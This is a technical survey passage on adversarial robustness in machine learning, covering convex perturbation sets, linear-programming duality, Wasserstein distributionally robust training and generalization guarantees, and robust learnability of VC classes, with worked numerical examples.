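Suppose the adversary may change each of two pixels by at most 0.1, with a total change of at most 0.15. For the direction w = (3, 1), we can bound w·δ over the allowed displacements δ by splitting w into (2, 0) + (1, 1). The limit per pixel gives (2, 0)·δ ≤ 0.2, and the limit on the total gives (1, 1)·δ ≤ 0.15, so w·δ is at most 0.35. This bound is exact because the displacement (0.1, 0.05) reaches it. Other splits give weaker bounds, such as 0.4 from the limit per pixel alone and 0.45 from the limit on the total alone. The support function is the smallest bound over all splits,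 and the split for each example can be optimized along with the weights during training.

The same idea works for any nonempty, bounded set described by linear inequalities Aδ ≤ r:

max {w·δ : Aδ ≤ r} = min {r·v : Aᵀv = w, v ≥ 0}.

Any v on the right gives an upper bound, since w·δ = v·(Aδ) ≤ v·r. The best v makes the two sides equal, by the duality theorem of linear programming. Gorissen and colleagues note that the minimization sign can therefore be dropped from a constraint. The worst case is at most d if some v gives a bound of at most d.

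When the adversary faces more than one restriction, the modeller must combine the restrictions before taking the hull, because the intersection of two hulls can be larger than the hull of the intersection. Suppose the adversary may change only one pixel, by up to 0.1, and a second restriction requires both pixels to change by the same amount. The only permitted displacement is zero. If the modeller replaces the first set by its hull, the diamond, and then applies the second restriction, the result contains (−0.05, −0.05), and the brightness score appears to fall by 0.1.

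Luxenberg, Malik and colleagues (2024), in *Specifying and Solving Robust Empirical Risk Minimization Problems Using CVXPY*, automate the dual calculation for convex sets. They demonstrate it by predicting the nightly prices of London Airbnb rentals from nine features, with 1,000 rentals for training and 500 for testing. The model is given only the square kilometre each rental lies in, not its coordinates. Robust regression over these squares predicts prices better than a model that ignores location. Intersecting each square with a disc around the city centre, whose radius is the rental's known distance from the centre, improves the predictions further. The predictions are then nearly as good as those of ordinary regression with the true coordinates, which has a typical error of 138 euros. But placing each rental at the centre of its uncertainty set works nearly as well as the best robust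 method, and they recommend against using robust regression for this problem. The example therefore shows that the method is convenient, but not that this problem requires it.

### Robustness as regularization

In the logistic formula, the penalty c‖w‖₁ is inside the loss. Ordinary regularization instead adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the total loss, to discourage overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, show that the two coincide when the adversary has one budget for the whole training sample. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and such a penalty. If the perturbations δ₁, …, δₙ of the n training inputs must satisfy ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c, then the worst total hinge loss is

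c‖w‖_* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b)),

provided that no halfspace labels the whole training sample correctly.

The loss cannot be higher, because perturbing xᵢ by δᵢ lowers its margin by at most ‖w‖_*‖δᵢ‖, so the total hinge loss rises by at most c‖w‖_*. The adversary achieves this rise by using the whole budget on an example that the classifier already gets wrong. The hinge loss of that example is already positive, so every further reduction of its margin adds to the loss. If the sample consisted of one example with margin 3, and ‖w‖_* and c were both 1, the margin would fall only to 2 and the hinge loss would stay at zero, so the formula would be too high by 1.

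The joint perturbation set need not be convex. Xu and colleagues also allow an adversary who can perturb only one training example, of their choice, by up to c. Averaging an attack on the first example with an attack on the second perturbs both, so these attacks do not form a convex set. Their convex hull is the set of attacks whose perturbations total at most c, and it gives the same penalty. If every example can instead be perturbed by up to c, the total over n examples can reach nc, which Xu and colleagues consider overly conservative.

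The result extends to kernel machines, which are linear in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The perturbations then act on the features. A small change to an input usually causes only a small change to its features, so robustness in feature space implies robustness to small input changes. This requirement may be stricter than necessary, because many points in a ball of features correspond to no input.

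Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, point out that Xu and colleagues reported no experiments. In the 2026 paper's tests, kernel machines without adversarial training withstood attacks better than neural networks with standard training, in some cases by 40 percentage points on multiclass tasks. This fits the theory, but comparing two kinds of model does not isolate the effect of regularization.

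For binary classifiers in general, *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on an equivalence between adversarial training and training with a penalty on a kind of length of the decision boundary, rather than on the size of the weights.

### When the replacement is free

Let R be the region where a classifier predicts the correct label of an example x. The classifier is robust on the perturbation set U(x) if U(x) lies inside R, and replacing U(x) with its convex hull keeps the robust loss at 0 if the hull also lies inside R. If R is convex, it contains the hull of every set it contains, so the replacement is always safe. If R is not convex, it contains two points a and b but misses some point between them. The perturbation set {a, b} then has a robust loss of 0, and its hull has a robust loss of 1.

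Replacing a perturbation set with its convex hull can raise the robust risk, even in one dimension. Suppose x = 1 has the label "yes", the adversary can replace it with −1, and the classifier outputs "no" on an input t only when |t| < 0.1. The classifier is right on U(x) = {−1, 1} but wrong at 0, which lies in the hull [−1, 1]. If every example is like this one, the classifier has a robust risk of 0 on the original sets and 100 percent on their hulls, so training on the hulls would reject it.

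The same classifier is linear in the features φ(t) = (t, t²), because it answers "yes" when t² ≥ 0.01. The two perturbations become (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the classifier is still right at their midpoint (0, 1). Taking the hull is therefore harmful only if it is done before applying the feature map.

For losses other than the 0-1 loss, the corresponding condition is that the loss is quasi-convex in the input, so that an average of two perturbations never gives a higher loss than the worse of the two. The hinge and logistic losses of a linear score satisfy this condition. Yadav and colleagues note that the loss of a model that is nonlinear in its input is in general not convex in the perturbation. The condition covers all possible perturbation sets, though, so a particular nonlinear classifier may fail it and still be correct on the hulls of the sets that actually arise.

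One label's region can be convex when the other's is not. In the one-dimensional example, the "no" region is an interval, so replacing a "no" example's perturbation set by its hull never changes whether the classifier labels the whole set correctly. Requiring both regions to be convex is much more restrictive. If both are also nonempty, the classifier must be a halfspace, apart from the boundary. This follows from the hyperplane separation theorem, by which any two disjoint, nonempty convex sets lie on opposite sides of some hyperplane w·x = b, though both may touch it. Since the two regions together fill the whole space, all points strictly on one side of the hyperplane get one label and all points strictly on the other side get the other.

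The labels on the boundary may follow a more complicated pattern. For example, a classifier in the plane could answer "yes" if x₁ > 0, or if x₁ = 0 and x₂ > 0. Both of its regions are convex, but neither is an open or closed halfspace. Katz, Nitica and Sergeev (2012), in *Characterization of tropical hemispaces by (P,R)-decompositions*, call a convex set with a convex complement a hemispace. They cite earlier work that describes hemispaces in ordinary space using coordinate-by-coordinate comparisons like this one.

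With more than two labels, a classifier has slightly more freedom. If it computes a linear score for each label and picks the highest, each label's region is convex because it is an intersection of halfspaces. The boundaries between labels are still flat.

### Networks with one convex region

Many real attacks aim for only one kind of error. A spammer wants a filter to pass spam as legitimate mail and gains nothing when it flags legitimate mail as spam. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents classifiers designed for this situation. In the simplest version, the filter flags a message x as spam when g(x) > 0, where g is a neural network built to be a convex function of its input. The network is convex because the weights between its layers are nonnegative and its activation functions are convex and never decrease.

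The region g(x) ≤ 0, which contains the messages that the filter passes, is a sublevel set of a convex function and therefore convex. So replacing a perturbation set by its hull is always free for legitimate mail, but not for spam, which is the label that needs protection. The guarantee for spam relies instead on the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangent plane:

g(z) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·(z − x).

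The filter flags z if the right-hand side is positive, so no perturbation within the certified radius g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖_* can get the message through.

For example, let g(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so that the filter passes only points in the unit disc. At x = (2, 0), g is 3 and its gradient is (4, 0), which gives a certified Euclidean radius of 0.75. This is valid but conservative, since the true distance to the disc is 1. The certificate covers every point with z₁ > 1.25. These points form a halfspace, which is convex, so a certificate that covers a perturbation set also covers its convex hull. But suppose the adversary can also replace (2, 0) with (−2, 0). The filter flags both points, so it is robust on this two-point set, but the certificate cannot establish this because it would also have to cover their midpoint, which the filter passes.

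Convexity also affects how hard it is to find the worst case. For spam, the adversary tries to minimize g, which is tractable because every local minimum of a convex function over a convex set is global. For legitimate mail, an attack would have to maximize g. Over a box in d dimensions, the maximum lies at one of the 2ᵈ corners, and finding it can be intractable. A halfspace avoids this difficulty because its score is linear and therefore easy to minimize or maximize over a box.

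*Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) applies the one-sided approach to power grids that may lose several components at once. The dangerous mistake is classifying an unsafe operating state as safe. If the network is convex, we can check that it never makes this mistake by solving a collection of convex optimization problems.

Pfrommer and colleagues allow more complicated regions by putting a fixed feature map in front of the convex network and dividing the certified radius by the largest factor by which the map can stretch a distance. They tested the approach on handwritten digits, malware, clothing, and photographs of cats and dogs. For ℓ1 perturbations, their certified radii were similar to or better than those of competing methods. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, the radii were comparable but not the best. Computing a certificate for a cat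 or dog photograph took about 0.002 seconds, compared with nearly 6 seconds for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input.

A single convex region may be less restrictive than it sounds. Pfrommer and colleagues could not reconstruct any cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set as a weighted average of dog images, or any dog image as a weighted average of cat images, so some convex network without a feature map classifies all of these images correctly. They also prove that M + N uniformly random points with two labels almost surely allow such a separation when the dimension is at least M + N. That theorem does not explain the result for cats and dogs, because there are 10,000 training images with only 3,072 numbers each. However, training did not find such a network. Without the feature map, their classifier reached only 73.4 percent accuracy on the training images,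 and they pose closing this gap as an open problem.

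## The view that convex costs make training and its guarantees work

Convex hulls help with linear classifiers, but for a neural network the worst input can be hard to find even in a convex set. Sinha and colleagues show that finding it in a box is NP-hard for some networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, t). They therefore replace the fixed limit on the adversary with a cost for each perturbation, weighted heavily enough to make the worst case easy to compute. This requires more of the cost than convexity. They also prove two uniform-convergence results, only one of which depends on the shape of the cost.

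### From a Wasserstein ball to a price

Write ℓ(θ; z) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on an input z, with the correct label held fixed. An adversary with an average budget of ρ picks a distribution P from the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the original distribution P₀, and the trainer wants the worst average loss over that ball to be small. Searching over distributions is hard. Duality replaces this search with a separate search for each example, by means of the robust surrogate

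φ_γ(θ; x) = sup over z of {ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, x)},

where γ is the price of perturbation. The adversary gains the loss at z and pays γ for each unit of cost.

One half of the duality takes a single line. Suppose a plan moves each original input X to a substitute Z at an average cost of at most ρ. Then

E[ℓ(θ; Z)] = E[ℓ(θ; Z) − γc(Z, X)] + γE[c(Z, X)] ≤ E[φ_γ(θ; X)] + γρ.

So every price gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The other half is a theorem of Blanchet and Murthy, by which the best price gives the exact value:

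sup over P in the ball of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + E[φ_γ(θ; X)]}.

The theorem does not require a convex cost. Sinha and colleagues give an alternative proof that assumes one, but their method can rely on the general version.

The training procedure fixes γ and minimizes the average surrogate over the sample. The trainer no longer chooses the perturbation budget in advance, and finds out afterwards how much perturbation the adversary used at that γ.

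### Why curvature in the cost makes the worst case easy to find

The method needs two assumptions about curvature. The cost must be strongly convex, which here means that c(z, x) − ½‖z‖² is still convex in z. The standard example is half the squared Euclidean distance. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most K times the distance moved. A smooth loss may curve upward, but no faster than ½K‖z‖², so ℓ(θ; z) − ½K‖z‖² is concave. The adversary's objective then splits into three parts:

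ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, x) = [ℓ(θ; z) − ½K‖z‖²] − γ[c(z, x) − ½‖z‖²] − ½(γ − K)‖z‖².

The first bracket is concave and the second is convex, so the first minus the second is concave. The last term is strongly concave whenever γ is greater than K, which makes the whole objective strongly concave. It then has a single maximum, which gradient ascent can reach from any starting point.

Suppose the loss is z²/2, for which K = 1, and the cost of moving from x = 1 to z is (z − 1)²/2. When γ > 1, the loss minus γ times the cost is largest at z = γ/(γ − 1).

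| Price γ | Worst-case input | Its cost | Its loss | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 50 | 60.5 | 5.5 |

At γ = 1 the two quadratic terms cancel and the objective becomes z − ½, which has no maximum. With a budget of 0.5 and γ = 2, the duality formula gives an upper bound of 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, which equals the loss at z = 2. No plan with an average cost of 0.5 can therefore cause a higher average loss than moving the input to z = 2.

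### Training with the surrogate

Each training step draws an example, finds its worst-case input by gradient ascent, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at that input. The adjustment can treat the worst-case input as fixed because, at the maximum, a small shift in that input has no first-order effect on the objective. Sinha and colleagues prove that the training gradient shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary nonconvex training, apart from a fixed error caused by stopping the gradient ascent early. As in ordinary training, the resulting model has a small gradient but may not be the best in its class. Their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as training without an adversary.

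The inner ascent slows as γ approaches K. In the example, the ascent starts at z = 1 and each step adds half the gradient. At γ = 2, each step halves the distance to the peak, and after 15 steps the error is about 0.00003. At γ = 1.1, each step removes only 5 percent of the distance, so after 15 steps z has reached 6.4, while the peak is at 11. A longer step would fix this in one dimension, but with many pixels the most sharply curved direction limits the step size.

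Strong concavity also helps the outer step, because any input that nearly maximizes the objective must be close to the maximizer. Without it, a nearly optimal input can move training in the wrong direction. For example, the maximum of θz over z between −1 and 1 is |θ|, which has slope 1 at θ = 0.01. The input z = −1 gives a value within 0.02 of that maximum, but its slope in θ is −1.

Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*, give an example of the same problem and avoid it by smoothing the maximum. They average exp(objective/μ) over all the allowed inputs, take the logarithm and multiply by μ. The result approaches the maximum as μ shrinks. This method doesn't require concavity, and the set of allowed inputs can be finite, but it needs more data. Halving the target gradient multiplies the number of samples by about 64 in their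 bound, compared with 16 in the bound from Sinha and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also use a weaker standard of convergence, which combines gradients from a small neighbourhood of the final parameters.

### Why plain convexity is not enough

The distance |z − x| is a convex cost, but it is linear on each side of x. Subtracting a linear function from a loss leaves its curvature unchanged, so z²/2 − γ|z − 1| has no maximum, however large γ is.

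When the cost is the square of the largest pixel change, an adversary that has changed one pixel by 0.1 can change another by up to 0.1 without increasing the cost. The cost therefore does not offset the curvature of the loss in that direction. Sinha and colleagues give an algorithm for this cost, but present it as a heuristic because their convergence guarantee does not apply.

A hard limit on the perturbation is the extreme case. Its zero-or-infinity cost is convex but flat within the limit, so changing γ has no effect and the adversary has to maximize the loss itself. With the loss z²/2 and a ball from −1 to 1, there are two equal maxima, one at each end, and gradient ascent from the centre does not move. The hardness result for ReLU networks also concerns a hard limit, in this case a box.

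A strongly convex cost also does not guarantee that gradient ascent finds the maximum if the loss has kinks. Suppose the loss is max(0, z), the cost is (z − x)²/2, the penalty weight γ is 2, and ascent starts at x = −0.1. The loss is flat there, so ascent stays at x and returns an objective of 0. Moving to z = 0.4 has a cost of 0.125 and gives a higher objective, 0.4 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.15. Raising γ shrinks the region where ascent fails but never removes it; at γ = 100, it still fails for x between −0.005 and 0. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the kink with an exponential curve.

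### Theorem 3: bounding the worst-case loss

The first uniform-convergence result concerns the loss. For a fixed price and a bounded loss, it states that with high probability, for all parameters θ and all budgets ρ at once,

worst-case population loss at budget ρ ≤ γρ + (1/n) · Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; xᵢ) + error,

where the error shrinks like 1/√n for a class of fixed complexity. Duality already bounds the left side by γρ plus the population average of the surrogate. What remains is to show that sample averages of the surrogate are close to population averages for every θ at once.

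Sinha and colleagues measure the size of the class by its covering number. The sup-norm distance between two losses is their largest difference at any input, and the covering number at radius r is the smallest number of functions such that every loss in the class is within r of one of them. A cover allows a finite set of functions to replace an infinite class, with a small extra error.

The proof needs a cover of the surrogates, and a cover of the losses provides one. Let d be the sup-norm distance between ℓ(θ; ·) and ℓ(θ′; ·). For any x and z,

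ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, x) ≤ ℓ(θ′; z) − γc(z, x) + d ≤ φ_γ(θ′; x) + d.

Taking the supremum over z on the left gives φ_γ(θ; x) ≤ φ_γ(θ′; x) + d. Swapping θ and θ′ gives the reverse inequality, so the two surrogates differ by at most d at every x. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) states this contraction explicitly.

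The argument doesn't depend on any property of the cost, because the same cost appears on both sides of the first inequality. It also works for a perturbation set U(x) of any shape, such as a ball, a star, or a pair of images with a sticker on different corners. If two losses differ by at most d everywhere, their maxima over U(x) also differ by at most d.

For example, suppose a class has one parameter between 0 and 1, its losses lie between 0 and 1, and changing the parameter changes the loss at any input by at most the same amount. Fifty evenly spaced models then cover the class to within 0.01. About 4,200 examples are enough, by the bound for finite classes, to estimate the average surrogates of all fifty to within 0.03 with 95 percent confidence. Every other model's average surrogate is within 0.01 of that of one of the fifty, both on the sample and in the population, so the total error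 is at most 0.05, and the same number of examples is enough for every cost.

However, a sup-norm cover is a demanding requirement. It is useless for an infinite class with the 0-1 loss, because two losses that differ at even one input are at distance 1. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that covering numbers can become prohibitively large for deep networks. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of losses can match random noise on the sample, is often smaller. But Chu (2026) points out in *Concave Certificates* that the supremum destroys much of the structure used to estimate it.

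Applying duality directly to a test set also avoids large covering numbers. The sum of γρ and the average surrogate over the test examples bounds their worst-case loss for any γ, with no statistical error term. The bound certifies the model only on those examples.

Either way, the surrogate must be computed, and the shape of the cost affects how reliably that can be done. The certificate is valid only if the computed surrogate is not too small, and an ascent that stops at a local maximum below the global one underestimates it. In the ReLU example, the ascent returns 0 when the true surrogate is 0.15. A strongly concave objective has no such lower maxima, so the only error left is a small one that more steps reduce.

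### Theorem 4: the achieved robustness level

A certificate computed with one penalty γ is valid for every budget ρ but tightest at only one. In the example with loss z²/2, the penalty γ = 2 gives the certificate 2ρ + 1, while the exact worst-case loss is (1 + √(2ρ))²/2. Both equal 2 at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 2 the certificate is 5 and the exact value is 4.5, and at ρ = 0 they are 1 and 0.5.

The budget at which they agree is the cost of the worst-case input. For a whole sample, it is the average

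(1/n) · Σᵢ c(z*(θ; xᵢ), xᵢ),

where z*(θ; x) is the input that attains the surrogate. This is the achieved robustness level. Theorem 4 states that the achieved level on the sample is close to the achieved level in the population, for all θ at once. The error is of order √(d/n) for a model with d parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes bounded inputs, a strongly convex cost, a penalty weight above K, and a limit on how fast either the cost or the loss changes with the input. It needs these stronger assumptions because the achieved level depends on where the maximum occurs, and the contraction argument controls only the maximum's value.

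Strong concavity controls the location too. Let z be the peak of the objective for parameters θ, and z′ the peak for θ′. If z is inside the input space, the gradient of the first objective is zero there. Changing the parameters to θ′ changes this gradient by at most M‖θ − θ′‖, where M limits how fast the loss's gradient in the input varies with the parameters. But an objective whose downward curvature is at least γ − K has a gradient of at least (γ − K)r at distance r from its peak. Therefore

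‖z − z′‖ ≤ M‖θ − θ′‖/(γ − K).

The worst-case input is unique and moves at most in proportion to changes in the parameters. A finite cover of the parameters therefore controls the achieved level of every model, just as a cover of the losses controlled the surrogates.

The factor 1/(γ − K) is large when γ is close to K. For example, if the loss is θz²/2 and x = 1, the peak lies at z = γ/(γ − θ). Raising θ from 1 to 1.01 then increases the achieved level from 0.50 to 0.52 when γ = 2, but from 50 to 63 when γ = 1.1.

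### When the worst-case input jumps

When the assumptions fail, a small change in the loss can make the achieved level jump. Suppose the cost is still (z − x)²/2 and the penalty parameter is still γ = 2, but the loss is zero except for a spike of height θ at distance 1 from x, which falls linearly to zero within 0.1 on each side. Moving to the tip has a cost of 0.5, which γ scales to a penalty of 1. If θ is below 1, the adversary stays at x, and the achieved level is 0. If θ is above 1, the adversary moves to the tip, and the level is 0.5. The achieved level therefore jumps at θ = 1, although the surrogate, max(0, θ − 1), is continuous in θ.

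The cost here is strongly convex, and the problem is the loss. Smoothing the spike would not help at this penalty weight, because a smooth bump that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 has a smoothness constant K in the hundreds. A penalty weight above K would make the adversary's objective strongly concave again, but the adversary would then incur a penalty of more than 100 to reach a loss of 1, so it would ignore the bump.

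Such jumps can make Theorem 4's conclusion false while Theorem 3's remains true. One example has a million equally likely inputs, all far apart, and a class of models whose losses have one spike next to each input. Every spike has height 0.99 or 1.01, and the class contains a model for every pattern of heights. All the surrogates are between 0 and 0.01, so their averages on any sample are within 0.01 of the population averages. But for any sample of 1,000 inputs, some model has the lower spikes next to exactly those inputs and the higher ones next to all the others. Its achieved level is 0 on the sample and almost 0.5 in the population.

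Even when the loss is smooth, the worst-case input can jump if the cost is convex but not strongly convex. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, with x = 0, loss θz, cost |z − x| and penalty coefficient 2. The objective is (θ − 2)z, so the worst-case input jumps from 0 to 1 as θ passes 2, and the achieved robustness level jumps with it. With the cost (z − x)²/2 instead, the worst-case input moves continuously, equal to θ/2 until it reaches 1.

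With a hard limit, the worst-case input can also jump. For the loss θz on a ball from −1 to 1, it switches from one end to the other when θ changes sign. The achieved level stays at 0 because every move inside the ball has cost 0, so its uniform convergence is trivial and gives no information about where the adversarial inputs are.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using a convolutional network with ELU activations. The cost was the squared Euclidean distance, without the factor ½, and its penalty weight was 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image, or about 0.37. They compared the method with ordinary training and with three forms of adversarial training that restrict perturbations to a ball around each example: the fast-gradient method, which takes a single step, an iterated version of it, and the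 projected-gradient method, which takes many steps and projects back onto the ball whenever it leaves. For a fair comparison, they set the ball's radius to the square root of the achieved robustness level. The iterative methods all took 15 steps.

Every model classified at least 99 percent of the unaltered test images correctly. Under projected-gradient attacks, all the adversarially trained models made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the model trained with the surrogate made the fewest. This held whether the attacks were limited by Euclidean distance or by the largest change to any pixel, even though training had used only Euclidean costs.

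The inner problem was strongly concave for 98 percent of the training images. The theorems about training and the achieved level assume a penalty that makes it strongly concave for every input and every setting of the parameters, so they do not cover this network. The network comes close enough to meeting this assumption to suggest that the theory describes most of what happened. Theorem 3 does not need strong concavity, but the computed certificate is reliable only where the ascent finds the true maximum. The plotted certificates also leave out the statistical error term.

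When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty on perturbations, which allows larger ones, the inner problem stopped being strongly concave for more than 10 percent of the images. The differences between the methods became less clear, and Sinha and colleagues describe their own method in this regime as a heuristic like the others. They also compared it with models trained on large perturbations limited by the largest change to any pixel. Their method still did better on unaltered images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially those limited in the same way.

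A smaller experiment varied the smoothness of the network instead. A network with hidden layers of four and two units was trained to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. With ELUs, a penalty weight of 2 made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data, and the learned boundary was symmetric. The same training method produced a lopsided boundary when the network used ReLUs. The experiment compares only one example of each kind, but the difference is what the theory predicts.

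### Later guarantees with fewer assumptions about the cost

Later work has mostly tried to strengthen the statistical guarantee. *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (An and Gao, 2021) already allowed hard limits and losses with kinks, but all its costs are built from norms, and its bounds have extra error terms. Others have looked for an exact guarantee that, with high probability, every model in the class has a robust loss on the sample at least as large as its ordinary loss in the population, with no error term.

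One way to get this guarantee is to make the Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution. With n examples of d-dimensional data, the necessary radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so in ten dimensions, halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proves that a radius of order 1/√n is enough, and halving that takes only four times as many examples. The proof uses the squared Euclidean cost, a convex and compact space of inputs, and twice-differentiable losses. The main theorem also requires each loss to fall away from its maximum at a certain rate. A second version drops this condition but gives a less explicit limit on the radius.

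*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) removes nearly all these restrictions. The cost only has to be continuous and equal zero exactly when the input does not change. The losses must be continuous and form a class of limited complexity, and the input space must be compact but need not be convex. The guarantees cover ReLU networks. They also allow nonconvex costs such as (√|a| + √|b|)², whose perturbation sets are four-pointed stars, and, for discrete data, the number of changed entries. They do not cover a hard limit, because a cost that jumps to infinity is not continuous.

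Le and Malick do use the surrogate's convexity in the multiplier γ, which holds for any cost. For a fixed input z, ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, x) is linear in γ, and the surrogate is a supremum of such expressions, so it is convex in γ. Where the surrogate is differentiable in γ, its slope is minus the cost of the worst-case input, so a jump in that cost appears as a kink. For a spike of height 1, the surrogate is max(0, 1 − γ/2), and its slope changes from −0.5 to 0 at γ = 2. Azizian and colleagues needed some of their assumptions to control such kinks, while Le and Malick handle them with tools for non-differentiable functions.

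The guarantee is trivial if the budget is large enough to move all the data to an input where some model's loss is highest, because that model's robust loss is then just its maximum loss. The number of examples required also depends on a constant that Le and Malick prove to be positive but estimate only for special cases such as linear and logistic regression. Finally, the guarantee applies to the exact supremum, and they leave scalable algorithms for finding it to future work.

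Birrell and Shen show that the best robust loss on the sample is close to the best robust loss in the population, for both hard limits and softer costs. The cost must be zero for moves up to some distance δ ≥ 0. Beyond that, it must be at least some suitable function of the extra distance t, such as a multiple of t². It need not be convex. For example, the number of changed pixels meets the condition with δ = 0 if brightness is bounded. Any change then has a cost of at least 1, and no two images are farther apart than some distance D, so the cost is at least (t/D)². Birrell and Shen also assume that the input space is convex and that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

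Because the best multiplier on the cost depends on the model and the data, the proof has to cover all multipliers at once. At very large multipliers the surrogate is almost equal to the worst loss within distance δ, so a finite grid of multipliers is enough. For the squared distance, with a loss that changes by no more than the distance moved and a cost that never exceeds 1, a grid of 1,250 multipliers gives an accuracy of 0.01. This adds about 7 to the logarithm of the covering number, which determines the number of examples needed. A hard limit needs no grid, and robust training then has the same covering-number bound as ordinary training. The error does not depend on the budget, whereas one earlier bound for powers of a distance grew as the budget shrank.

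Chu drops even more assumptions. The loss need not be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz, the cost need not be a metric, and the input space may be unbounded. The method first computes the most the loss can rise at any training example when the adversary moves that example by at most a given distance. It then takes the smallest concave function above this curve, which accounts for an adversary who moves some examples far and leaves others in place. With the spike of height θ and a budget on the average squared distance, the curve is 0 at first and reaches θ at a squared distance of 1. The concave function rises in a straight line from 0 to θ over that range, so an average squared distance of 0.25 raises the loss by at most θ/4. The adversary achieves this by moving a quarter of the data to the tip of the spike. But to extend such a bound to new data, Chu needs a budget of order n^(−1/d),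 which brings back the dependence on dimension that Azizian and colleagues had removed.

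## The view that robust learning does not need convex sets

Le and Malick's guarantees still require continuous costs and losses. Another line of theory allows any nonempty perturbation set, uses the 0-1 loss and measures a class of classifiers by its VC dimension.

A class is robustly learnable if, for every ε > 0, some learner can find, with high probability, a classifier whose robust risk is within ε of the best in the class. The sample size it needs must not depend on the data distribution. A proper learner, such as robust empirical risk minimization, always outputs a member of the class, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of several members. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation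 sets, but that for some of these classes every proper learner fails.

### Why proper learners can fail

Suppose three inputs have the label "yes" and their perturbation sets are non-overlapping round balls. Each of the three classifiers in the class outputs "no" at one point, in a different ball for each classifier, and "yes" everywhere else. Only two of the three inputs appear in the data, equally often, and the learner is not told which two.

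A learner that sees one example can rule out the classifier that fails there, but it has to guess between the other two. Half the time it picks the one that fails on the other input in the data, which has a robust risk of ½, so the learner's average robust risk is ¼. Yet a majority vote of all three classifiers is right everywhere, because no two of them answer "no" at the same point.

A few more examples would reveal both inputs, so the proof uses a larger problem with 3m inputs, classifiers that each fail on m of them, and data drawn from 2m of them. For some choice of those 2m inputs, any proper learner that sees m examples has an average robust risk of at least ¼. The final class combines one such group for every m, and each classifier labels all the inputs of the other groups "no". So no sample size is enough for a proper learner, even though the class has VC dimension 1 and every perturbation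 set is a ball.

This class is contrived, but proper learning can also fail for linear classifiers. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) consider halfspaces whose boundary lies within a fixed distance W of the origin. In the plane, every such boundary cuts a circle centered at the origin with radius slightly more than W, so every classifier outputs "yes" somewhere on the circle. They divide the circle into arcs so that, for each arc, some classifier outputs "yes" nowhere else on the circle. All examples have the label "no", and each perturbation set is a union of arcs, chosen so that every arc is in the perturbation sets of m of the 3m examples. Every classifier therefore fails on at least m examples, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

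Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that such sets are unlikely to arise in practice. But proper learning would still fail if we replaced each union of arcs with its convex hull, because a halfspace has the same robust loss on a set as on its hull. The positive result of Cullina and colleagues for halfspaces does not apply because it requires every perturbation set to have the same shape, and these hulls differ in shape.

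### Learning by majority vote

Montasser and colleagues prove their positive theorem by combining boosting, which builds an accurate vote from weak classifiers, with sample compression, which bounds the risk of a classifier determined by a few examples. The simplest case is when some classifier in the class is perfectly robust.

Given any weighting of the perturbed training inputs, boosting needs a classifier that does moderately well on it. By ordinary VC theory, there are n of these inputs, with n proportional to the VC dimension v, such that every member of the class that labels them all correctly is wrong on less than a third of the total weight. Each of the n inputs is a perturbation of some training example. Robust empirical risk minimization on just those training examples gives a classifier that is right on all their perturbations, including the n inputs, so it is wrong on less than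 a third of the weight.

The boosting algorithm finds such a classifier, raises the weight of the inputs it gets wrong, and repeats. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right on each perturbed input. There may be infinitely many perturbed inputs, but the algorithm can produce only finitely many classifiers, one for each choice of n training examples. If each of these classifiers gives the same answer on a whole group of inputs, one input can represent the group.

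The number of voters can then be reduced. The dual VC dimension, v*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers, is the largest number of classifiers that produce every possible pattern of answers as the input varies. Randomly selecting a number of voters proportional to v* changes the share of correct votes on any input by less than 1/18. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority stays correct.

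The final vote depends on only k training examples, where k is of order v·v*, so the other m − k examples act as a test set. A fixed classifier with robust risk above ε is right on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are at most mᵏ ways to choose the k examples, so with probability at least 1 − δ the robust risk of the vote is at most

(k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k).

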